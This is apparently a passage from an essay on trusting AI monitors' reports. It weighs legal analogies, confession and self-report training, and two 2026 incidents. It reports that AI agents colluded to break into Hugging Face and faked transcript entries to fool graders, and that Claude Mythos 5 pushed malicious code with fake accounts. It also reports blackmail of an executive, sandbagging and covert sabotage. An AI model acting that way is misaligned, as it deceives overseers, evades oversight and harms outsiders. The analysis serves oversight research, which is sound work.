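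The threat of prison may still keep some witnesses honest. If a lie would win a witness $20,000 and a conviction would be as bad for her as losing $1 million, the lie isn't worth the risk when the chance of conviction is above 2%. In a civil trial the chance is probably far lower. Either witnesses overestimate it, or they mostly tell the truth for other reasons, or courts miss many lies.

### An experiment with 21 oaths

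Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested the effect of a promise by itself. In their online game, 21,506 people in the UK and US could make money by evading a tax. Each player took either no oath or one of 21 oaths that a panel of 44 researchers had proposed, evaluated and selected. The 22 conditions had an average of nearly 1,000 people each.

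Ten of the oaths significantly increased tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. According to Prague University of Economics and Business' *Management summary*, the best one cut evasion nearly in half. Evasion without an oath was therefore probably a little under 20%. The researchers could not reliably detect any effect from the other eleven oaths.

A false entry in an online game is not perjury, so fear of a perjury charge cannot explain the improvement. However, a witness who stands to lose her house has a much stronger reason to lie than someone playing for small sums. The results also suggest that courts shouldn't assume their traditional wording works, since about half of the wordings experts chose did not work.

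An operator could test different promises of honesty in a monitor's instructions in the same way, using sessions where the operator already knows what happened. Asking directly can help. Anthropic describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly changed a research job and disclosed this only when asked directly to attest to its work.

A model's promises about its future conduct deserve less weight. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how they would behave in nine kinds of test, then measured how the models actually behaved. The models' predictions about themselves were no more accurate than their answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The models also understated harmful behaviour more when asked about themselves.

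### The no-penalty argument

The main argument against treating an AI as a witness has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Testimony earns trust because courts can make a witness pay for lying.
2. Nobody can make an AI pay.
3. So an AI's testimony earns no such trust.

The conclusion follows, but the word "such" limits it. Someone who accepts both premises can still trust an AI for a different reason, the way she trusts a thermometer.

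Punishment also contributes less to trust in people than the first premise suggests. Perjury charges are rare, most witnesses cannot be sued over their testimony, and some oaths change behaviour even without a threat of prosecution. Courts accept readings from instruments, which cannot be punished, because someone has tested the instruments.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a thermometer has nothing to gain from a false reading, while a monitor might behave as if it did. Its developer might have accidentally rewarded silence during training, or it might share a hidden goal with the agent it monitors. It would then be more like a witness with a stake in the case. This is a good reply about lying, but many of the monitor errors that researchers have measured are mistakes of judgement, such as misreading what a user had agreed to. The threat of prison would not stop a person from making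 those mistakes either.

The second premise is true of the AI itself. It has no money to pay a fine. Its developer can retrain or delete it, but this deters only a model that foresees the punishment and acts to avoid it. Such a model might just get better at hiding its mistakes. In tests that Anthropic reported in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them.

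But the law often makes someone other than the speaker pay. An employer can be liable for an employee's careless statement, and an operator could be liable for its monitor's. Suppose the operator in the payment software case agrees to pay $10,000 whenever a false alarm leads to a suspension, and $200,000 whenever the monitor misses real tampering. If the probability that a session is bad is *p*, staying silent costs the operator $200,000*p* on average, and raising an alarm costs $10,000(1 − *p*). The alarm is cheaper once *p* exceeds 10/210, or about 5%. If the payments match the customer's losses, the operator will want to set the alarm threshold where the customer would. If the contract penalised only false alarms, silence would always be cheaper.

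The operator would also have a reason to test its monitor, and so would any insurer, which would need error rates to set a price. But the operator cannot correct a lie it cannot detect. An employee who deceives her employer at least risks her own job. A penalty on the operator improves the monitor's reports on average but does not deter the monitor from any particular lie, so any restraint on the monitor itself has to come from its training.

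### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes an attempt to train a model to report its own misconduct. After the model answers a user, the software prompts it for a second output, called a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate model grades the confession only for honesty. This grade does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating.

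OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. By OpenAI's definition, this appears to be a share of all answers rather than of violations, so the share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be 11% if the model did so in 40% of the tests, and 44% if it did so in 10%.

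A model could in principle learn to fool the grader of its confessions. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect models to confess honestly instead. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time. But the model can easily admit that it cheated and point to the code that proves it, and the grader can easily check that code. If an honest confession convinces the grader more than half the time, it earns more reward than a lie. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line where a caller can turn herself in, collect a reward, and keep what she gained from the offence.

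One experiment supports this explanation. The researchers asked a model for texts with a set number of words in each sentence and used a grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the grader became worse at spotting its failures. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but these became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

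In January 2026 Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference because its confessions were already mostly accurate. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had failed to follow an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. Results got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it was trying to stay below a score that would have stopped its deployment.

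The theory works best for admissions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* pointed out that checking a model's report that everything is fine is as hard as checking the original work. A grader that can't do that check may reward a false report. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion rather than an attempt to mislead. This is encouraging, but it also means the tests contained few deliberate lies for the training to correct.

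*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest reporter in a small add-on set of weights. The developer switches these weights off while the model works, so training the reporter cannot affect how the model does its job. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to flag their own covert misconduct. In their tests with GPT-4.1, this reduced undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%.

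### How training differs from deterrence

The threat of a penalty can give a witness a reason to tell the truth without changing her other motives. It can affect even statements that nobody ever checks, because she doesn't know when she makes them whether anyone will. But if she is confident that she won't be caught, the threat gives her no reason to tell the truth.

A monitor is trained before it writes its report on the payment company's agent, and it usually receives no reward or penalty for how honest that report is. The engineer is relying on a habit the model learned on other cases, which she hopes will carry over to hers. If the habit is sound, the model would stay honest even where a calculating witness would see a safe chance to lie. But if its graders were easy to fool about edited test files, the model may have learned to mislead people about them, and no threat at the time of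 the report would change that.

Someone relying on a report can look up the penalty for perjury and the number of prosecutions, but can judge a monitor's habit of honest reporting only through tests on similar cases. An operator could also have its monitor list the weaknesses of its own report, such as which parts of the transcript it skipped and which conclusions were guesses. The operator would need to check these lists against known cases too.

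Confession training also depends on the developer keeping its word. If OpenAI used confessions to penalise the misconduct they revealed, a model could get more reward by not confessing. Similarly, if prosecutors offered a gang member immunity and then charged him on the basis of his own testimony, few others would accept such an offer. The payment company can safely reject work because of a confession, but the developer should be careful about using such rejections to train its next model.

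### Signatures on AI-drafted police reports

One way to attach a penalty to an AI's statement is to have a person sign it, as some police departments already do. Their software drafts an officer's report from her body camera recording, and she edits and signs it. In a California State Senate press release, Kate Chatfield, head of the California Public Defenders Association, warned that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

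California's SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates police reports written wholly or partly by AI (Vince, 2025, *New Calif. Law Outlines New AI Police Reporting Guidelines*). Under the bill's text (GovBuddy, 2025, *SB 524*), police departments must have a policy that requires each such report to name the AI programs used and to disclose prominently that AI wrote some or all of it. The officer must sign to verify that she reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The department must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

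The digital rights group EFF supported the bill, arguing that the software's design hid which parts the officer had written and made it hard to tell whether an officer was lying about what the AI wrote. A defence lawyer who has the first draft can see what the officer changed. But only the final report counts as the officer's statement, so the lawyer can't present the draft as the officer's earlier account.

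An officer is better placed to check a draft than an engineer countersigning a monitor's report, because the officer was there. When police in Heber City, Utah, tried out software that drafts reports, one draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because a film was playing in the background. Any officer would catch that error. But if a draft said that a suspect reached for his waistband before the officer shouted, when he actually did it afterwards, the officer could easily miss the mistake and might later remember the event the way the draft described it.

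A signature becomes a formality when the signer would have signed whatever the document contained. A department can use the kept drafts to look for this. If 5% of drafts contain a factual error and an officer has signed 200 in a row without changing a word, about ten of them should have needed a correction, and the chance that none did is less than 1 in 28,000. A department could also plant errors in a few drafts, count how many the officer catches, and correct the rest before filing. SB 524 requires neither check, and it sets no penalty of its own for signing a report unread. Departments buy the software to save time, so officers face some of the same pressure that Jeffrey Stephan faced with his piles of foreclosure affidavits.

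The required wording does help. California already makes it a crime for an officer to file a report containing an important statement that she knows is false. An officer who never read the draft can say she did not know. But if she also signed a statement that she had reviewed the draft, she knew that statement was false, whether or not a prosecutor could build a case on it.

The statement the engineer signs should likewise describe what she did. She would know if "I compared the two versions of the test file on 4 March" was untrue, but she could sincerely sign "The monitor's report is accurate" without having checked anything.

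### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Two American states have passed laws that penalise large AI developers for false statements about catastrophic risk. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final amendments to 27 March 2026.

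Both laws apply to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties, and the fines for false statements, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* are nearly identical in places, but the deadlines and penalties differ:

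| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
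| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general |

A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it follows its own published safety framework. Both laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

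These laws cover statements that are true but misleading, such as Bronston's answer about the Zurich account, which perjury does not. A developer could break them by truthfully announcing that its monitors had found no serious misconduct when it had switched them off for a month. The exemption requires a statement to be reasonable as well as sincere, which a developer might find hard to show if it had relied on a monitor it had never tested.

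Monitors' reports can also affect when incident deadlines start. Critical safety incidents include cases where a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In New York, the 72 hours can start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a well-supported alarm could start that period. This gives developers an unfortunate incentive not to look for such incidents, because they are then less likely to learn of any.

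Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) also objects that SB 53 has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments. Whistleblowers may partly fill this gap. Employees can report a large developer's false statements about its framework, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A comment on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the fines give companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers cannot stay completely silent, because both laws also fine them for failing to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but they can still say less in interviews and blog posts, where they might have been more frank.

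The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and a developer with a lot to gain from a false statement might fear the publicity more than the fine. California legislators cut their state's maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's maximum fines were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

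Neither law would help the payment company. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Older laws are broader, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes. But if the company wants the operator to pay for a wrong report about a test file, their contract should set the amount owed for missed tampering as well as for false alarms.

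## The evidence about two AI incidents of July 2026

Twice in July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be taking tests acted against real outsiders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The investigators had the same problem as the engineer in the payment software case, but with far more to read. For the first incident, they had a huge collection of records but could not run the main model again, whereas they could replay the AISI test.

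### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that the agents were each supposed to do alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve within the rules, and they were looking for ways to cheat.

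Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating the incident at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or what agents did later on OpenAI's own computers.

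The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for records, and OpenAI decided what to provide. It eventually supplied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning text. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions.

### Finding the missing transcripts

The first set of transcripts was badly incomplete. OpenAI had picked about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. METR took a random sample of the agents' messages and checked whether the set included the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It found transcripts for only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

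OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set of transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that used the message board. METR took a new sample of 100 messages and found the exact action that produced each of 93 messages and the probable writer of six more. It concluded that it had the right agents but only a little over 90% of their activity on the board, because some transcripts stopped early or were missing stretches lost when an agent's computer reset.

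But both records came from OpenAI, so comparing them could not rule out that the company had withheld messages and transcripts together. METR also found that agents had sometimes communicated elsewhere, though it thinks these messages were a small share of the total.

### Transcripts with false entries

Some agents had tampered with the evidence by developing ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. They believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got by cheating, though OpenAI ran no such check. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total.

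A hash of each transcript would not have revealed the false entries, because the software had saved exactly what the agents gave it. All the false entries that METR found were small, obvious tests. METR argues that agents capable of hiding large changes would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind, and it saw none. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out an agent that went straight from small tests to large hidden changes, and METR acknowledges that successful tampering might be invisible in the transcript.

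There was also a gap in the custody of the messages. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a week after the period under study. By then, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator powers over the system that stored the messages. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents edited the messages, since they had little reason to, but it could not rule this out. In court, a gap like this would usually affect how much weight the messages deserved.

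The transcripts did not record the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from neighbouring times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The general order of events is therefore well supported, but a claim that one agent acted a minute before another may not be.

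### An accused model reads the evidence

At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 150 hours to read one transcript of three million tokens. Reading 1,300 of them would take almost a century of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators themselves read many of the messages and some passages from the transcripts, mostly passages that the agents had picked out.

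GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had described the change as harmless. Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first account might have made it sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved the change.

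Sol also made plainer mistakes. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR did not notice Sol lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

These weaknesses matter most for findings that something rarely happened, such as METR's finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people rather than automated checks. If Sol overlooked or excused deceptions, the investigators would not have seen them. An early search for deception had missed all the false transcript entries.

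The results also depended on how the investigators worded a search. One search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%.

Using AI was still the right choice, since nearly all the transcripts would otherwise have gone unread. As a further check, people could have read a random sample in full and counted what Sol had missed, which would have been useful. An unrelated model could also have reread some transcripts, though it might have made some of the same mistakes as Sol.

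### Why the agents attacked

METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym would grade their work, rather than to steal answers. The circumstances support this, because the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and were worried about a grader they imagined.

The other evidence is the agents' reasoning text. An analysis agent labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the grading system and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it assigned each agent one main motive, that motive was the grading system for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30.

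METR had no time to check these labels in detail, and thinks the two motives were often hard to separate. An agent looking for someone else's transcript might have wanted the answer in it or a clue to how it had been graded. It is therefore well established that the agents were interested in the grading system, but less certain that this was the more common motive. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the findings, lists learning about the grader as the most common reason without mentioning that an AI did the labelling. Someone who read only the summary could easily mistake the ranking for the investigators' own reading of the transcripts.

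The evidence that some agents knew they were going too far is more direct. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Anyone who opens the transcript can read that sentence. It is harder to tell how common such thoughts were, and the searches for them covered only 10 to 30 transcripts.

The investigators could not test any of these explanations by experiment, for example by changing whether an exercise was solvable and seeing whether the agents still attacked. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either.

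### How independent the report was

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It also allowed at most 30 exact quotations from the agents' reasoning, although a private version had contained more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

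The investigators also had a reason to be tactful. A harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and METR admits that this concern affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. An AI investigator with no right of entry can refuse payment and so avoid a financial auditor's worry about losing a fee, but it still has to worry about losing access.

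OpenAI commented on several drafts, so it could contest the findings. Hugging Face can compare the findings with its own records, and its account of when it locked the agents out matches the transcripts. Most other readers cannot check how the investigators interpreted the transcripts.

### Claude Mythos 5 in the British test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

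Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. If both organisations counted the same runs, other models did so in only one of the remaining 79. With 43 runs, the true share of Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

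AISI wrote the records, ran the test and investigated what went wrong, so it had an interest in blaming the model instead of its own settings. Anthropic had an interest in blaming AISI's settings instead of the model. Both made admissions against their own interests, which makes their accounts more believable. The Record quotes AISI as saying that its own design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree". *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called its model's behaviour severe.

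The records also have outside support. The maintainer can describe what arrived, and the website that hosts the project received the code and the messages. By the time of iTnews' report, AISI had searched around 40,000 older transcripts for incidents it had missed. That search is useful, but its size doesn't show how often it would overlook a real case.

### What the replays changed

The hardest question was whether Mythos 5 knew that it was dealing with real people. In August AISI was uncertain how far the model had recognised this, according to a passage from its technical report quoted by Willison. An agent that believed the maintainer was part of the exercise would have made a dangerous mistake without intending to harm anyone.

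Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran models through it again. They read the models' reasoning during the replays and asked the models directly about the limits of the task. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

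AISI (2026) also found that telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. If the model had attacked because it believed nobody was real, this information should have reduced the attacks, so the belief seems often to have been more of an excuse than a reason.

This inference has a serious problem. The people in the replays were simulated, because AISI could not let the model attack real people again. A model that recognized the simulation and disbelieved the statement that the target was real would have been correct. Its answer to a direct question may also differ from what it assumed in the middle of a long task. The replays weaken the excuse, but they don't show what the model believed in July.

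The excuse had less support in this incident than in four earlier ones that Anthropic investigated. In those, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In this incident, AISI had switched the internet on deliberately.

Sincerity may matter less in deciding whether to trust the model than it would in a criminal trial, because an agent that has convinced itself that people are simulated can still hurt them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar results in models from other developers, and warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. In the payment case, a monitor that read "this test is obsolete" in the agent's reasoning would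 need to check whether that was true before accepting it as an explanation.

### Where AISI and Anthropic disagree

The two organisations published their investigations on the same day, 23 October. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they more often recognised a test. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested.

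Both explanations could be partly true. To weigh them, researchers could compare only the runs in which a model showed no sign of suspecting a test. If newer models still attacked less in those runs, that would support the training explanation, although a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Replays that look more like ordinary work would also help.

Readers can judge the evidence here better than in the Hugging Face report, because two investigators with different interests examined the same incident and could challenge each other. But few outsiders can repeat the experiments, since Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only.

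### What a notary could certify

A careful notary with access to the files could certify some of the findings in both investigations. Others depend on judgement, including some that look like simple facts. For example, the figure of 700 attackers came from an AI that decided which agents' actions counted as taking part in the attack.

| Finding | Notary or expert? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI gave the investigators particular files on a particular day | Notary, if she was present |
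| An agent's transcript contains a sentence about what the user had authorised | Notary |
| The command shown in that transcript is the one that ran | Expert, because agents falsified some entries |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Expert, including evidence of how often the AI's labels were wrong |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn about the grader | Expert |
| The maintainer received malicious code from a certain account | Notary, from the hosting site's page |
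| Mythos 5 controlled that account | Expert, by matching the transcript to the site's records |
| Mythos 5 did not really believe that its targets were simulated | Expert, and still open to dispute |

A notary would have added little to the first investigation's most important conclusions, but she could have helped by taking a sealed copy of the messages on 13 July, before agents gained more control over the system that stored them.

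### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. These claims were still allegations in early December.

Whether the attack was foreseeable depends largely on what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. The investigators' seven questions did not cover this, but their report contains some leads. An agent gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June. Agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some evaluations, and on 7 July it approved a restart. Several researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. A court would have to decide how the state could prove these events, for example with OpenAI's incident records or by questioning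 the staff involved.

If California's rules of evidence apply, a court would presume that a printout of the transcripts accurately represents the stored data, unless someone produces evidence against this. The presumption would not settle whether the stored data match what the agents did, so the parties could still argue about the false entries, the missing stretches and the week before OpenAI copied the messages.

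The agents' own words raise a hearsay question. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that a traffic camera's images and data were not hearsay, because state law defines a statement as something a person makes. A court would have to decide whether that reasoning extends to an agent that writes sentences about what its user allowed. It might also matter whether the state offered such a sentence to prove that the user had set a limit or only to show that the agent had considered that limit.

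The state could call the investigators as witnesses. In *People v. Sanchez* (2016), the same court held that an expert may not repeat case-specific facts from someone else's out-of-court statement as true, unless other evidence proves them or a hearsay exception applies. The investigators could testify about passages they had read themselves. For conclusions that rest on Sol's reading, a court would have to decide whether Sol's labels are like a colleague's notes or like an instrument's output. It might also have to decide whether using a language model to sort transcripts is a new scientific technique, since California requires such techniques to be generally accepted among scientists.

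Either side might want to run experiments on the deactivated research model. OpenAI could object that access would expose trade secrets or be dangerous, and the state could reply that nobody can test an explanation of the attack without access. A court would then have to decide whether a neutral expert could run the model under secure conditions, and what to do if OpenAI could no longer restore the July version.
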